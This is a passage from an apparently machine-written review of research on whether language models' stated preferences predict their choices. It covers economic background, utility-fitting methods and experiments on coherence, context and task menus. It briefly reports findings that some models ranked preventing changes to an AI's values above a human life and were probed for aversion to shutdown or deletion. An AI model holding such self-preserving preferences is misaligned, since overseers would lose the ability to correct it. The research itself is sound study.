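# Stated and revealed preferences in language models: testing whether elicited preferences predict choices with consequences

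## What stated and revealed preferences mean for a language model

Researchers can ask a language model what it prefers, much as they would ask a person. Given a choice between writing a short story and sorting a list of words, a model may answer that it would rather write the story, and it may keep giving that answer however they word the question. A stated preference is an answer like this one, given when nothing further follows from it. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what someone chooses or does. Both terms come from economics, and since 2025 a small literature has applied them to language models to find out whether a model's stated preferences predict its behavior.

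If the model's stated preference for the story reflects more than wording, it should also affect what the model does. The model should pick the story when offered both tasks. If assigned the sorting, it might decline when the prompt allows that, or accept an offer to write a story instead. It might also put more work into the story than into the list. These behaviours need not occur together. A model could pick stories at every opportunity and still sort lists as carefully as it writes, so its stated preference would predict its choices but not its effort.

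### The background in economics

Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of revealed preference in 1938. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to use a consumer's choices to work out whether a change in prices had left that consumer better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says he also had the more radical aim of defining preferences by choices, without referring to mental states at all. Most economists have not adopted that definition.

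Economists worry about the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. Some goods, such as the survival of an endangered species, have no market price, so economists ask people what they would pay for them, and people overstate the amount. List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, pooled 29 experimental studies and found that people overstated their preferences about threefold in hypothetical settings. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, pooled 131 studies and found that several remedies reduced the bias, including making the survey consequential for respondents.

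The usual cure is an incentive-compatible design, one in which a participant does best by choosing truthfully. Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, give a short proof for the simplest case, a yes-or-no vote on one public project. It needs four conditions: voters care about the outcome, the authority can make them pay, the vote concerns that project alone, and more yes votes never lower the project's chance of going ahead (and sometimes raise it). Write U₁ for the value a voter places on the project, U₀ for the value of leaving things as they are, and P for the probability that the project goes ahead. A voter who votes against their own preference changes their expected utility by

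[P(false vote) − P(true vote)] × (U₁ − U₀).

If someone wants the project, the second factor is positive, and a false "no" can only lower P or leave it unchanged, so the product is never above zero. If they don't want it, the second factor is negative, and a false "yes" can only raise P or leave it unchanged, so the product is again never above zero and they cannot gain by lying in either case.

Vossler and colleagues then asked people in Quebec to vote on planting rows of trees on farmland. Three versions of the vote with real payments gave statistically equivalent estimates of what people would pay. A fourth, with no immediate financial consequences, gave a different estimate, but the difference disappeared among participants who thought their answers had more than a weak chance of influencing policy.

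Vossler and colleagues, reviewing earlier studies that used repeated choices between described goods, note that hypothetical answers tended to be inaccurate for totals, such as overall willingness to pay, but roughly accurate for trade-offs between attributes. A language model's stated ranking might likewise have the right order but misstate how strong the preferences are. That is a possibility to test, and the threefold figure from human studies is not a correction factor for models.

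### Four grades of evidence

Evidence about a model's preferences comes in four grades, according to what follows from its answer.

| Grade | The story and the list | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | "Do you prefer writing stories or sorting lists?" | Nothing |
| Choice in a hypothetical scenario | "You are an office assistant with a free hour. Story or list?" | Nothing, since the office does not exist |
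| Choice with a described consequence | "If you choose the story, a charity will receive ten dollars." | The prompt announces a payment that nobody makes |
| Choice carried out | "Choose one and do it now." | The model writes the story or sorts the list |

When a model simply states a preference, it may only be repeating what people usually write about stories and lists. A scenario makes the question more specific, but it also gives the model a role, and the answer may reflect that role rather than the model's own preference. Telling the model that a donation depends on its choice adds a consequence, but the model can't check whether the donation will be made. When the model has to do the task it chooses, the consequence occurs in the same reply as the choice.

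Papers differ on which choices count as "revealed" preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) uses the term for a model's choice between two hypothetical investment portfolios. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) uses it for answers to invented moral dilemmas. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) uses it only for choices that the model has to carry out. Readers who see the term in an abstract therefore need to check the prompt to know what kind of choice was tested.

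### The dispute over *Alignment Revisited*

*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) made the distinction explicit, although the choices it used to measure "revealed" preferences were all hypothetical. It used 23 general questions, each setting two principles against each other, and put each question in eleven wordings. A model's stated preference for a principle was the share of those wordings on which it favoured that principle. The paper then put the same principles into 124 concrete scenarios, changing one factor at a time, such as the number of victims or the gender of the person deciding. The model's revealed preference was the share of scenarios in which it chose the matching option.

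Their simplest measure is the distance between the two shares. If a model backs pay by contribution on 9 of 11 general wordings and in 5 of 10 scenarios, the deviation is |0.50 − 0.82|, or 0.32. Across all 23 questions, the average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, more than a third of the whole scale for each. GPT-4.1's deviation was smallest on fairness (0.203) and largest on reciprocity (0.617). The comparison excludes Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral replies to 84% of the general questions on average, even though the prompts demanded one of two answers.

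Gu and colleagues also report Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The models differ more on this measure, with 0.697 for GPT-4.1 and 0.424 for Gemini. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign of deeper change in GPT's internal reasoning, but that is hard to accept, because both measures come from the same counts of answers, which contain no information about what goes on inside the model. The divergence also grows quickly whenever a model moves towards an answer it had almost never given to the general question.

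Wang and colleagues raise a more basic objection. When asked in one of the general questions whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, GPT-4.1 answered yes. In the scenarios, the model controls a car heading for five pedestrians. It swerved when that would kill one other person and stayed on course when swerving would kill two. The car was imaginary, and neither reply affected anyone. Wang and colleagues write that this was "not an actual choice that the model plausibly inferred it was facing". On their view, the experiment compared two kinds of statement and did not test revealed preferences.

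The prompts have other weaknesses. Nottingham, a co-author of *Mind the Gap*, accepts forced choices between two options but objects to telling a model that it is "Peter", with an attractive appearance and a salary, and then asking whom it likes. The general question paired with that scenario is also odd, because it asks whether *people* put looks before money when they choose partners. A model can hold a view about people without sharing their tastes, so its two answers can differ without being inconsistent. A model can also accept one death to save five but refuse to accept two, without contradicting itself.

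The evidence still supports a narrower conclusion, that these two models' answers to a general question were a poor guide to their answers about particular cases. This matters to anyone planning to rely on a values questionnaire, but it doesn't show what either model would do if a choice had effects.

The size of this gap depends on which answers the model is allowed to give, so a gap between two hypothetical measures can be an artefact of the response format. Mahajan and colleagues ranked 16 values for each of 24 models, once from direct comparisons between values and once from 3,000 dilemmas, and correlated the two rankings (1 means the same order, 0 no relation). When the model had to pick a side in both, the correlation for Llama 3.1 405B was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the direct comparisons also allowed "equal preference" and "depends", because weak comparisons no longer counted.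 When the dilemmas allowed those replies as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because few firm choices remained.

### What can count as a consequence for a model

In experiments with people, the consequence of a choice is usually money, which researchers can assume participants want. No equivalent exists for language models, and researchers disagree about what could replace money.

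Wang and colleagues argue that having to do the chosen task is enough of a consequence. Their models name one of two options on the first line and then have to do it. They compare this with incentive-compatible experiments in economics, with the task taking the place of a human participant's payment. They make the same point when they discuss whether models might recognise that they are in a test, writing that in either case "the models' choices have real consequences for them, and they know this". *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how descriptions of users affect models, adopts both the method and the argument.

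Of the four conditions for a truthful vote, this design meets the one linking answer to outcome very well, because the story the model picks is what comes next. It is less clear that the design meets the condition that participants care about the outcome. An experimenter can assume that people care about money, but whether a model cares about a list of words is close to being the question under investigation.

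Tagliabue and Dung (2025) ran into this difficulty in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*. They let Claude models move among four rooms containing letters. In one condition, they charged 20 coins to enter the room that matched the model's favourite topics and 2 coins to enter a room of hostile criticism. Claude Sonnet 4's share of choices for its favourite topics fell from 55% to 28%, and Claude Opus 4's fell from 42% to 36%. But the experimenters never explained what the coins were worth, and they concede that the models were only told of costs and rewards. It is therefore unclear what these meant to the models, which might even have treated a cost as something good.

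Their caveat concerns coins, which are merely announced to the model, and a defender of the task-based design can reply that the model actually has to do the task. That difference is real, but it isn't obvious that producing text is a burden to something that does nothing else. In one comparison, Wang and colleagues offered a choice between 80 and 160 temperature conversions. The longer job takes more tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes). They treat tokens as a measure of effort, but describe this as the best proxy available in the absence of a better understanding. No experiment has shown that the extra 80 conversions are a burden to the model.

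The difference between a described consequence and a real one is also smaller than it looks. For their longest tasks, a set of professional assignments, Wang and colleagues cut the model off after 300 tokens to save money. They argue that this does no harm, because the model chooses without knowing that the cut will come. They are right about the choice, since the text before it is the same whether or not the experimenter will let the model finish. But then the choice depends on the consequence that the prompt gives the model reason to expect, and the Quebec experiment suggests the same about people. A task still has an advantage over a promised donation, because the model itself will write the story a line later, while nothing in the conversation could confirm that a charity received ten dollars.

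The task-based design is enough to predict what a model will do. If a model reliably picks stories over lists, a user who lets it choose will get stories, whether or not sorting lists has any downside for the model. Claiming that the outcome matters *to the model* requires more evidence, such as the model giving up something it otherwise pursues. Wang and colleagues imply this stronger claim when they write of consequences "for them", but their experiments do not establish it.

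### Preference without experience, and why it matters

Philosophers have long disagreed about how much the word "preference" implies. The encyclopedia entry *Preferences* describes one view in which a preference is an attitude that causes a person to act, and another in which it is only a tendency to act in certain ways. Research on language models mostly uses the word in the second sense, to mean a disposition to choose one thing over another. Wang and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences or moral status, and Tagliabue and Dung present their behavioural tests as measures of preference, not of conscious experience.

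It is fairly certain that models have preferences in this thin sense, because their choices are far from random. But a model disposed to name the story when asked may not be disposed to write it when given the chance, and neither disposition guarantees a disposition to write it well. Each of the three needs a separate test.

The safety concern is that models may have values nobody meant to instil. The post *do llms have desires*, which discusses experiments by Zhou and Ackerman (2026) in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, reports that models choosing between pairs of outcomes valued people from sub-Saharan Africa much more than people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims much more than Christians. Such rankings are a serious fault in a system that gives advice or allocates resources if they guide what it does, but they matter much less if they appear only when a researcher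 asks. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers may not know which preferences they have trained into a model, so the link between preferences and behaviour may become relevant to safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models write better when a preferred outcome depends on it. The models did not, and they conclude that seemingly misaligned preferences of this kind are likely not a safety concern. That conclusion is too broad for evidence about effort alone, because a model can give slanted advice without trying any harder. Slama and colleagues found that all five models they tested gave donation advice in line with the models' own preferences.

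The same evidence bears on whether a model's interests deserve weight. Tagliabue and Dung start from the view, common to many theories of welfare, that having one's preferences satisfied goes together with being well off. They leave open whether models have any welfare. If models do, a preference that appears in both what a model says and what it does is a better guide to that welfare than one that appears in only one of them. The post on Zhou and Ackerman's work concludes from their null result that preferences that don't affect behavior should not count as evidence of emotion or of good and bad experiences. Tagliabue and Dung would be slower to conclude this, because on their account a null result may mean only that the test does not suit the kind of system being studied.

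## Eliciting a stated ranking and checking that it holds

A model's behaviour may fail to match its stated ranking because the model doesn't act on the preferences it states, or because the ranking was mostly noise. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to test how well the ranking holds before looking at behaviour.

### From pairs to utilities

The first step is to list options, which should be of the same kind as those in the later behavioural test. For a test of which tasks a model takes on, the options should be tasks rather than world events. Describing all the options at about the same length helps, because a model that favours long descriptions could otherwise seem to prefer whatever they describe.

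Researchers then ask about the options two at a time. Models tend to hedge when asked openly what they value, and a choice between two options leaves less room for that. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' taste in films, also cites evidence that rankings fitted to pairwise choices are more reliable than rankings models give directly.

The researcher has to present each pair in both orders because of position bias, a tendency to choose an option for its place in the question. The labels can also affect the choice, so *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) replaces "A" and "B" with random identifiers. It also varies the instructions, and some versions tell the model that it is a professional comedian judging jokes. This is a bigger change than swapping in a synonym, because the model may then give the preferences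 it thinks a comedian would have. The researcher also repeats each question, often ten times in each order, to measure how often the model chooses each option in a pair.

Suppose the model picks the short story over the word list in 18 of 20 answers, and the word list over a batch of temperature conversions in 14 of 20. The Bradley–Terry model turns such counts into utilities. It gives each option x a number u(x) and sets the probability of choosing x over y to

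P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−[u(x) − u(y)]).

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any difference in utility into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. The probabilities depend only on differences, so adding the same amount to every utility leaves them unchanged, and the researcher has to choose where zero lies.

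The 18 answers against 2 imply a utility gap of ln(18/2), or 2.2, between the story and the list. The 14 answers against 6 imply a gap of 0.85 between the list and the conversions. The story should therefore lie about 3.0 above the conversions, and the model should choose it over them about 95% of the time. The model has not yet been asked about this held-out pair, so its answers will test the fitted utilities. With more options, the pairs never agree exactly, and a computer searches for the utilities that make the whole set of answers most probable.

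Some papers report Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, which use the same formula in different units. The odds of winning are 10^(gap/400) to 1. A gap of 600 points, or 3.45 on the logistic scale, means odds of about 32 to 1, a win rate of about 97%. Gaps this large are hard to measure well. If a model picks the same option in all 20 answers, the best-fitting gap is infinite, and the reported figure depends on how the software keeps it finite.

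The Thurstonian model, the main alternative, lets the utility of an option vary from one answer to the next. Each utility follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the model picks whichever option comes out higher on that occasion:

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take two options whose means differ by 1. If both variances are 0.5, the better option wins 84% of the time, and if both are 2 it wins only 69%. Bradley–Terry has no separate term for how erratic the answers about a particular option are. When all the variances are equal, the two methods give almost the same ranking, although their utilities are in different units.

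### *Utility Engineering* and its measures of coherence

The present method comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which applied it to 23 models and 500 outcomes. The outcomes ranged from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each prompt presented two outcomes as observations about the world, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply.

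Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so asking about each pair 20 times would take about 2.5 million answers per model. Mazeika and colleagues therefore started with a random selection of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often, and fitted a Thurstonian model to the answers. They then repeatedly added pairs of outcomes that had similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far, refitting the model each time.

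They also propose an explanation for position bias. When they offered GPT-4o either $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. At $10,000 it took the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it took the car. They conclude that always answering "A" expresses indifference, and they found that utilities fit much better when they counted such answers as 50–50. The example is persuasive, but the fit would also improve if the model leaned towards "A" and only a strong preference could overcome that. The difference hardly matters for the ranking, since both explanations place the two options close together.

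Mazeika and colleagues measure coherence partly by how often a model's choices form a cycle, in which it picks x over y, y over z, and z over x. Coin flips would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but for the largest models the rate was below 1%. Larger models also gave more decisive answers, and their fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately. Coherence rose with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects that they used to measure capability. They conclude that value systems emerge in language models as the models grow.

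A simple linear predictor could also recover much of the ranking from the models' internal activations, more accurately in larger models. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Open questions are a harder test than A-or-B choices because the model has to produce the option itself, but the choices are still hypothetical.

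The paper's best-known results are exchange rates. For each good, such as lives saved in one country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utilities of different quantities N. They then calculated how many units of one good had the same utility as one unit of another. For GPT-4o, one life in Japan was worth roughly ten in the United States. Because the curve is logarithmic, these rates are sensitive to errors in the fit. If a is 1 for both countries, a difference of 2.3 in b gives a rate of ten to one, and an error of 0.7 in b doubles or halves the rate.

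### What held-out accuracy leaves open

Newer models give equally consistent results. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports held-out accuracy for seven models on religions, animals, countries and policies. The average was 94.4% and the lowest of the 28 figures was 88.9%. The same models did not write better when a preferred outcome depended on their writing.

The two findings are compatible. Held-out pairs use the same wording as the pairs used to fit the utilities, and their options have already appeared in other pairs. A high score shows that the model answers one kind of question by a consistent rule, but not what the rule is. A model that always picked the option with more letters would never produce a cycle and would have close to perfect held-out accuracy, but this would give no reason to expect it to work harder for the options it picked.

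Accuracy also depends on which pairs the researcher holds out. A model's choice between a kayak and a parrot is harder to predict than its choice between a kayak and an asteroid strike, so two equally consistent models can get quite different scores if one faced more near-ties. A good fit also doesn't show that a single scale is the best description, and the title of *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* states the opposite.

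A more demanding test changes the options in a way that should have a predictable effect. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from Mazeika's list and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. "A human is happy for ten minutes" became a seven-step ladder, from a faint flicker of contentment to happiness beyond anything the person had ever felt. After an audit, they kept 100 ladders. When asked to choose between two steps of the same ladder, models picked the better one 97.3% of the time.

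They then compared every step with 30 unrelated outcomes, collecting 20 answers for each comparison. A model that prefers more happiness to less should choose a happier step at least as often as a less happy one, whatever the alternative. On average, only 59.5% of the series rose from the bottom step to the top without a reversal. In an example from *Incoherent Values?*, a web presentation by their laboratory, MINT, the alternative is saving one alligator from death. The model GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose human happiness less often at the fourth step than at the third, and less often at the seventh than at the sixth.

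The 59.5% is hard to interpret because a series of seven points fails the test if it dips even slightly, while a completely flat series passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1% with reasoning turned on, but its average curve was notably flat, and only 58.0% of its series showed a statistically significant trend, the lowest figure of all. It may have scored high partly because the steps made little difference to its choices. The base version of GLM-4.5, which had no training as an assistant, scored 10.1%, yet 87.4% of its series showed a significant trend.

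The ladders do weaken the link between coherence and capability. Among the GPT-5.4 models with reasoning turned off, the smallest scored 25.3%, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Turning reasoning on raised these scores to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. Reasoning does not always help, though, as it lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's score from 79.5% to 70.7%.

### Allowing neutral answers

A forced choice also records a preference when a model has none to report. When Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral replies to their general questions about values, between 48.2% and 100% of each model's replies were neutral.

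Leaving out the neutral replies brought the stated ranking closer to the models' forced choices in dilemmas, but the ranking then depends on each value's win rate in the remaining comparisons. A value that beat only weak rivals and drew neutral replies against strong ones will rank too high. Bradley–Terry fitting would correct for this because it accounts for which rivals a value has beaten.

When the dilemmas also allowed neutral replies, Mistral's 8B models gave them in nearly every dilemma, and Gemma 3 4B replied "equal" in about 70%. This left few firm choices, so the low correlations in that version don't show that these models act against their stated values.

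The response format also affects whether more capable models appear to show closer agreement between the two rankings. Mahajan and colleagues checked this for the 16 models that had an independent capability score. The correlation between capability and agreement was −0.2 when both tests forced a choice, −0.04 when both allowed neutral replies, and 0.58 when only the stated test allowed them. A researcher who used only the last format would report that agreement improves with capability.

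### Changing the context

Mazeika and colleagues had shown that the utilities they measured held up when the questions were translated, misspelled, relabelled or preceded by software logs. But in all of these tests the model was still answering a survey question. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. In a fifth condition, the models received only the question. The researchers asked about every pair among 50 outcomes, ten times in each order, and let the models reason before answering.

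The overall rankings were very similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, but on average 60.8% of a model's outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The correlation can stay high despite these changes because the list included extreme outcomes, such as nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease. These stay at the ends of the ranking while neighbouring outcomes in the middle change places.

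Some of the changes affect comparisons that safety researchers care about. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one human death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions in the video blog and for none in the other three contexts.

In a companion experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had models compare countries on traits such as beauty and democracy. Changing the context significantly altered Llama 3.3 70B's choices in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for rewording the question and 5% for changing the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Rewording the question is therefore a fairly easy test of whether a ranking holds.

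Trhlik and colleagues also report that exchange rates shift by a factor of 2.47 across five contexts. They define an exchange rate as the ratio of two utilities, with the outcome "no change" set at zero. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. Mazeika's rates count units of goods, so the number of lives a model would trade may not change by the same factor. Comparing the largest and smallest of five readings also exaggerates the shift, because noise alone would make them differ. The average shift between two contexts was a factor of 1.55.

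They concede that they cannot tell whether the context changes the model's preferences or only its prediction of what a user wants in a Reddit post. Someone who wants to predict behaviour can partly avoid this problem by asking for the ranking in the setting where the behaviour will occur. The question without context is not necessarily more neutral than the others, and in this experiment its rankings were among the most unusual of the five.

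### Changing the format

All these studies ask, in some form, which of two things is better. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) gives models a game instead. The model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, with the goal of scoring as many as possible. Picking 3 also brings an unwelcome consequence, such as shutdown, deletion or reduced computing power, with a strength between 0 and 10. In a sixth version, picking 2 brings free time. The consequences are only described and never carried out. If the model stops picking 3 at a certain strength, that switching point indicates how much it objects.

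Mikaelson and colleagues tested eight models on six consequences and collected 550 answers for each of the 48 combinations. The strength of the consequence had a statistically significant effect on the choice in 23 combinations. They judged only five combinations (10.4%) coherent and found no trade-off in 26 (54.2%). Their introduction gives the coherent share as 8.3%, or four of 48. Four combinations had a sharp threshold, so this figure appears to leave out the only one with smooth adjustment, Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to restrictions on its capabilities.

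Neither figure is good evidence of incoherence. A model that picks 3 every time shows no trade-off, but it is following the prompt's instructions. The coherence criterion is also strict, because it requires the share of 3s to change in one direction across all eleven strengths. GPT-4o's share of 3s moved by 90 percentage points as the restrictions on its capabilities grew, but the combination still counted as weak because the change was uneven.

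Mazeika and colleagues find coherent preferences almost everywhere, then, and Mikaelson and colleagues find them almost nowhere. The two studies used different models, outcomes and questions, so any of these could explain the disagreement. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, set out to isolate the question. Eight models faced the same 15 outcomes, including shutdown, human oversight, repetitive work and memory between conversations, in five formats, with five repeats of each. The formats were:

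- Mazeika's forced choice between two outcomes;
- Mikaelson's game, with the strength of the consequence in numbers;
- a similar game, with the strength in words;
- a direct question about how much of one outcome is worth how much of another;
- a request to predict which of two outcomes the model would choose.

### How generalisability theory divides the scores

Hung analysed the scores with generalisability theory, a method from psychological testing. It treats each score as one of many that a researcher could have collected, with other questions or on another occasion. It estimates how much of the variation in the scores comes from each source, and then how closely a new set of questions would reproduce the result.

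The five formats produce scores in different units, so Hung first rescaled the scores to the same average and spread within each model and format. This leaves only the pattern of high and low scores across the 15 outcomes. Hung then divided the variation in those patterns as follows.

| Source | Variance | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.1883 | 17.9% | An outcome scores high or low for all models in all formats |
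| Format and outcome | 0.3124 | 29.7% | A format raises or lowers an outcome for all models |
| Model and outcome | 0.0279 | 2.7% | One model scores an outcome differently from other models, in every format |
| Model, format and outcome | 0.1963 | 18.6% | One model scores an outcome differently, but only in some formats |
| Remainder | 0.3279 | 31.1% | Repeats of the same question give different answers |

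Only the third and fourth rows describe lasting differences between models. The share of these differences that depends on the format is 0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279), or 87.6%. Some of that share could arise by chance, so Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which the format made no difference. The simulated share averaged 27.8% and never exceeded 44.2%.

The generalisability coefficient runs from 0 to 1 and gives the proportion of the variation in a measured profile that a new set of formats and repeats would reproduce. Averaging over five formats divides the format-dependent part by 5, and averaging over five repeats in each format divides the remainder by 25:

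0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.348.

With one format and one repeat, the coefficient is 0.051. Reaching 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 formats with five repeats each. Adding repeats helps much less than adding formats. With the same five formats, even unlimited repeats would raise the coefficient only to about 0.42.

These figures measure how well the method tells models apart, a narrower question than whether one model's ranking holds. If every model preferred engaging work to repetitive work in every format, that preference would be stable and could predict behaviour, but it would fall in the first row of the table and add nothing to the coefficient. Counting the first row as signal and the second as error gives a coefficient of about 0.65 for a single model's whole ranking at five formats and five repeats. With one format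 it is about 0.27, and reaching 0.80 would take about 11 formats. These results are better than Hung's headline result, but still poor for studies that used only one format.

The formats also fall into groups. Averaged over models, the scores from forced choice and self-prediction correlated at 0.99, so these two formats measure almost the same thing. The two games correlated at 0.86. The correlation between forced choice and the games was 0.01 when strengths were given in numbers and −0.29 when they were given in words. Hung accepts that the negative correlation might come from one scale being reversed by mistake, since part of the wording for that game was new. The lack of agreement is less surprising given that the formats measure different things. A model could rank shutdown far below repetitive work and still ignore both in a game whose stated goal is to score points.

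*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It tested whether models' answers fit a single set of dollar values and found large inconsistencies that depended on the form of the question and on the model. The paper cautions that people are also inconsistent when they state what they would pay, so a model's inconsistency should be compared with theirs. This caution also applies to Hung's study.

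The coefficient was much higher than average for some individual outcomes, reaching 0.894 for human oversight and 0.769 for the acceptance of criticism. It was zero for deletion of the model's weights, reduced computing power, leaving a distressing conversation, and memory between conversations. The five formats revealed no stable differences between models on these four outcomes, but this doesn't show that the models are indifferent to them.

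Hung did this work alone in a short research sprint. The analysis needs a score in every cell of the design, which ruled out three of the eight models. Hermes 3 often ran into the length limit. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18.4% of the questions and answered zero to every scored question about exchange rates. Llama 3.1 70B also returned too few usable scores. The main figures therefore describe five models. The 87.6% figure is fairly robust within these data. It stayed between 77.7% and 93.4% when Hung removed any one format, any one remaining model, or four outcomes that fitted the verbal scale badly.

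Hung planned a behavioural task but never built it, which is the more serious gap for this report. All five formats collect statements, so the study can show that their results conflict but not which format, if any, predicts what a model does.

### Checks before using a ranking

A ranking meant to predict behaviour should pass the following checks before the behavioural test begins.

1. Divide the repeats into two halves, fit utilities to each half and correlate them. If the halves disagree, more repeats are needed before any other check is worth running.
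2. Report held-out accuracy separately for close and distant pairs, and compare it with the accuracy of a trivial rule, such as choosing the longer description.
3. Include a few options in weaker and stronger versions. The stronger version should do at least as well against the same rivals, allowing for sampling error.
4. Ask the questions again with "equal" and "it depends" among the replies. Pairs that become mostly neutral are near-ties, and the behavioural test should not rely on their order.
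5. Use at least one format that isn't another forced choice. If money is short, this is a better use of it than more repeats. In Hung's design, going from five formats to ten would raise the coefficient from 0.348 to 0.516, whereas going from five repeats to ten would raise it only to 0.378.
6. Ask for the ranking in the context of the behavioural test. If the model will choose tasks as an office assistant, the stated questions should come with the same instructions.
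7. Count refusals and unreadable replies for each option. A model that refuses to compare the options it most dislikes will leave a gap in exactly the part of the ranking that matters most.

Few rankings will pass every check, but a study can continue after a partial failure. If neighbouring options swap places but the top and bottom of the list stay the same, the behavioural test can pair options from the top with options from the bottom. If the order changes throughout with the format, researchers can learn little about the model from a weak correlation with behaviour, even after a statistical correction for unreliable measures. Researchers should also fix the ranking, and the list of pairs that passed, before seeing any behavioural results. Otherwise, with five formats and several contexts to choose from, they could easily find a ranking that fits by chance.

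## Offering menus of tasks that the model must carry out

A ranking that passes these checks still consists only of answers to questions. The simplest way to attach a consequence is to show the model two tasks and have it name one on the first line of its reply, then do that task in the rest. For the short story and the word list, the prompt would contain both assignments in full, including the words to sort. A program can read the choice from the first line, and the text below it shows whether the model did the task it named. Researchers should count the trials in which it did the other task, or neither, because the choice had no consequence in those trials.

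Menus of two tasks are enough to fit Bradley–Terry utilities. Larger menus need a different statistical model. A menu also needs an opt-out to show that the language model would rather do neither task.

### Keeping the options comparable

A model may pick the story because that task is shorter, easier or listed first. Unless researchers hold these features constant or vary them deliberately, the utilities will reflect them as well as any preference for stories.

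A task's length includes both its description in the prompt and the output it requires. Researchers can measure output length by giving the model each task on its own and counting the tokens in its replies. If the answers can be checked, they can also use these trials to measure difficulty. A model that sorts lists correctly 95% of the time but converts temperatures correctly only 60% of the time may choose sorting because it is more likely to get it right.

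Harmfulness can outweigh every other feature of a task. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, fitted utilities to choices among 6,000 tasks. For the model Gemma 3 27B, the three lowest-ranked of the better-measured tasks were all harmful requests, including one about bribing disgruntled employees. A single harmful option will therefore determine the choice in most menus that include it. To study harm, Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful tasks with harmless ones on the same topics. The ranking also depended on the character the model played. When a prompt told Gemma to be a cruel man who enjoys suffering, its utilities correlated at −0.15 with its usual ones, so any instructions about role have to stay the same throughout a test.

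Small changes of wording can matter as much as the task. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, added a short prefix to one of two tasks. When the prefix was a promise of $1,000 for success, five models chose that task 81% of the time on average. When it was a warning that the task was probably too difficult and effort pointless, they chose it 12.5% of the time. A researcher could accidentally cause a milder effect with a phrase like "this challenging assignment" in one description. The format of the menu is worth varying too. *Do LLMs have stable preferences*, a small study of GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, collects answers both as free text and as structured data, and offers either one task per option or two in sequence.

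The order of the options needs the most care. Wang and colleagues randomised it and estimated each model's position bias as an extra term in the Bradley–Terry formula. For occupational tasks, Llama 3.3 70B's bias towards the first option was 964 Elo points. Models that reason before answering had a smaller average bias on these tasks, 101 points against 417 for the others. If Llama preferred one task to another by 200 points, the formula implies that it would pick the preferred task 99.9% of the time when that task came first and about 1% of the time when it came second, so a single answer would reveal almost nothing about the tasks. Random ordering cancels the bias only over many answers, whereas showing each pair in both orders cancels it within the pair. Gilg and colleagues used both orders when they steered Gemma's choices between tasks by altering its internal activations.

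### Dislike of a task or dislike of length

Wang and colleagues tested 20 models from ten companies, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for about $800. In their first experiment, models chose between two versions of the same task, one twice as long as the other. Three of the six tasks were tedious: converting temperatures, sorting words and writing numbers as Roman numerals. The other three were creative: crossword clues, one-sentence metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms. The shorter version had 5 to 80 items, or 1 to 16 for metaphors, which take more words each. With five lengths per task and 30 trials at each length, every model made 900 choices.

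If a model picks the shorter list of words to sort, it may dislike sorting or it may dislike long outputs. The creative tasks help to separate these explanations. For each task, Wang and colleagues fitted the curve

P(chooses shorter) = σ(a + b log₂ T),

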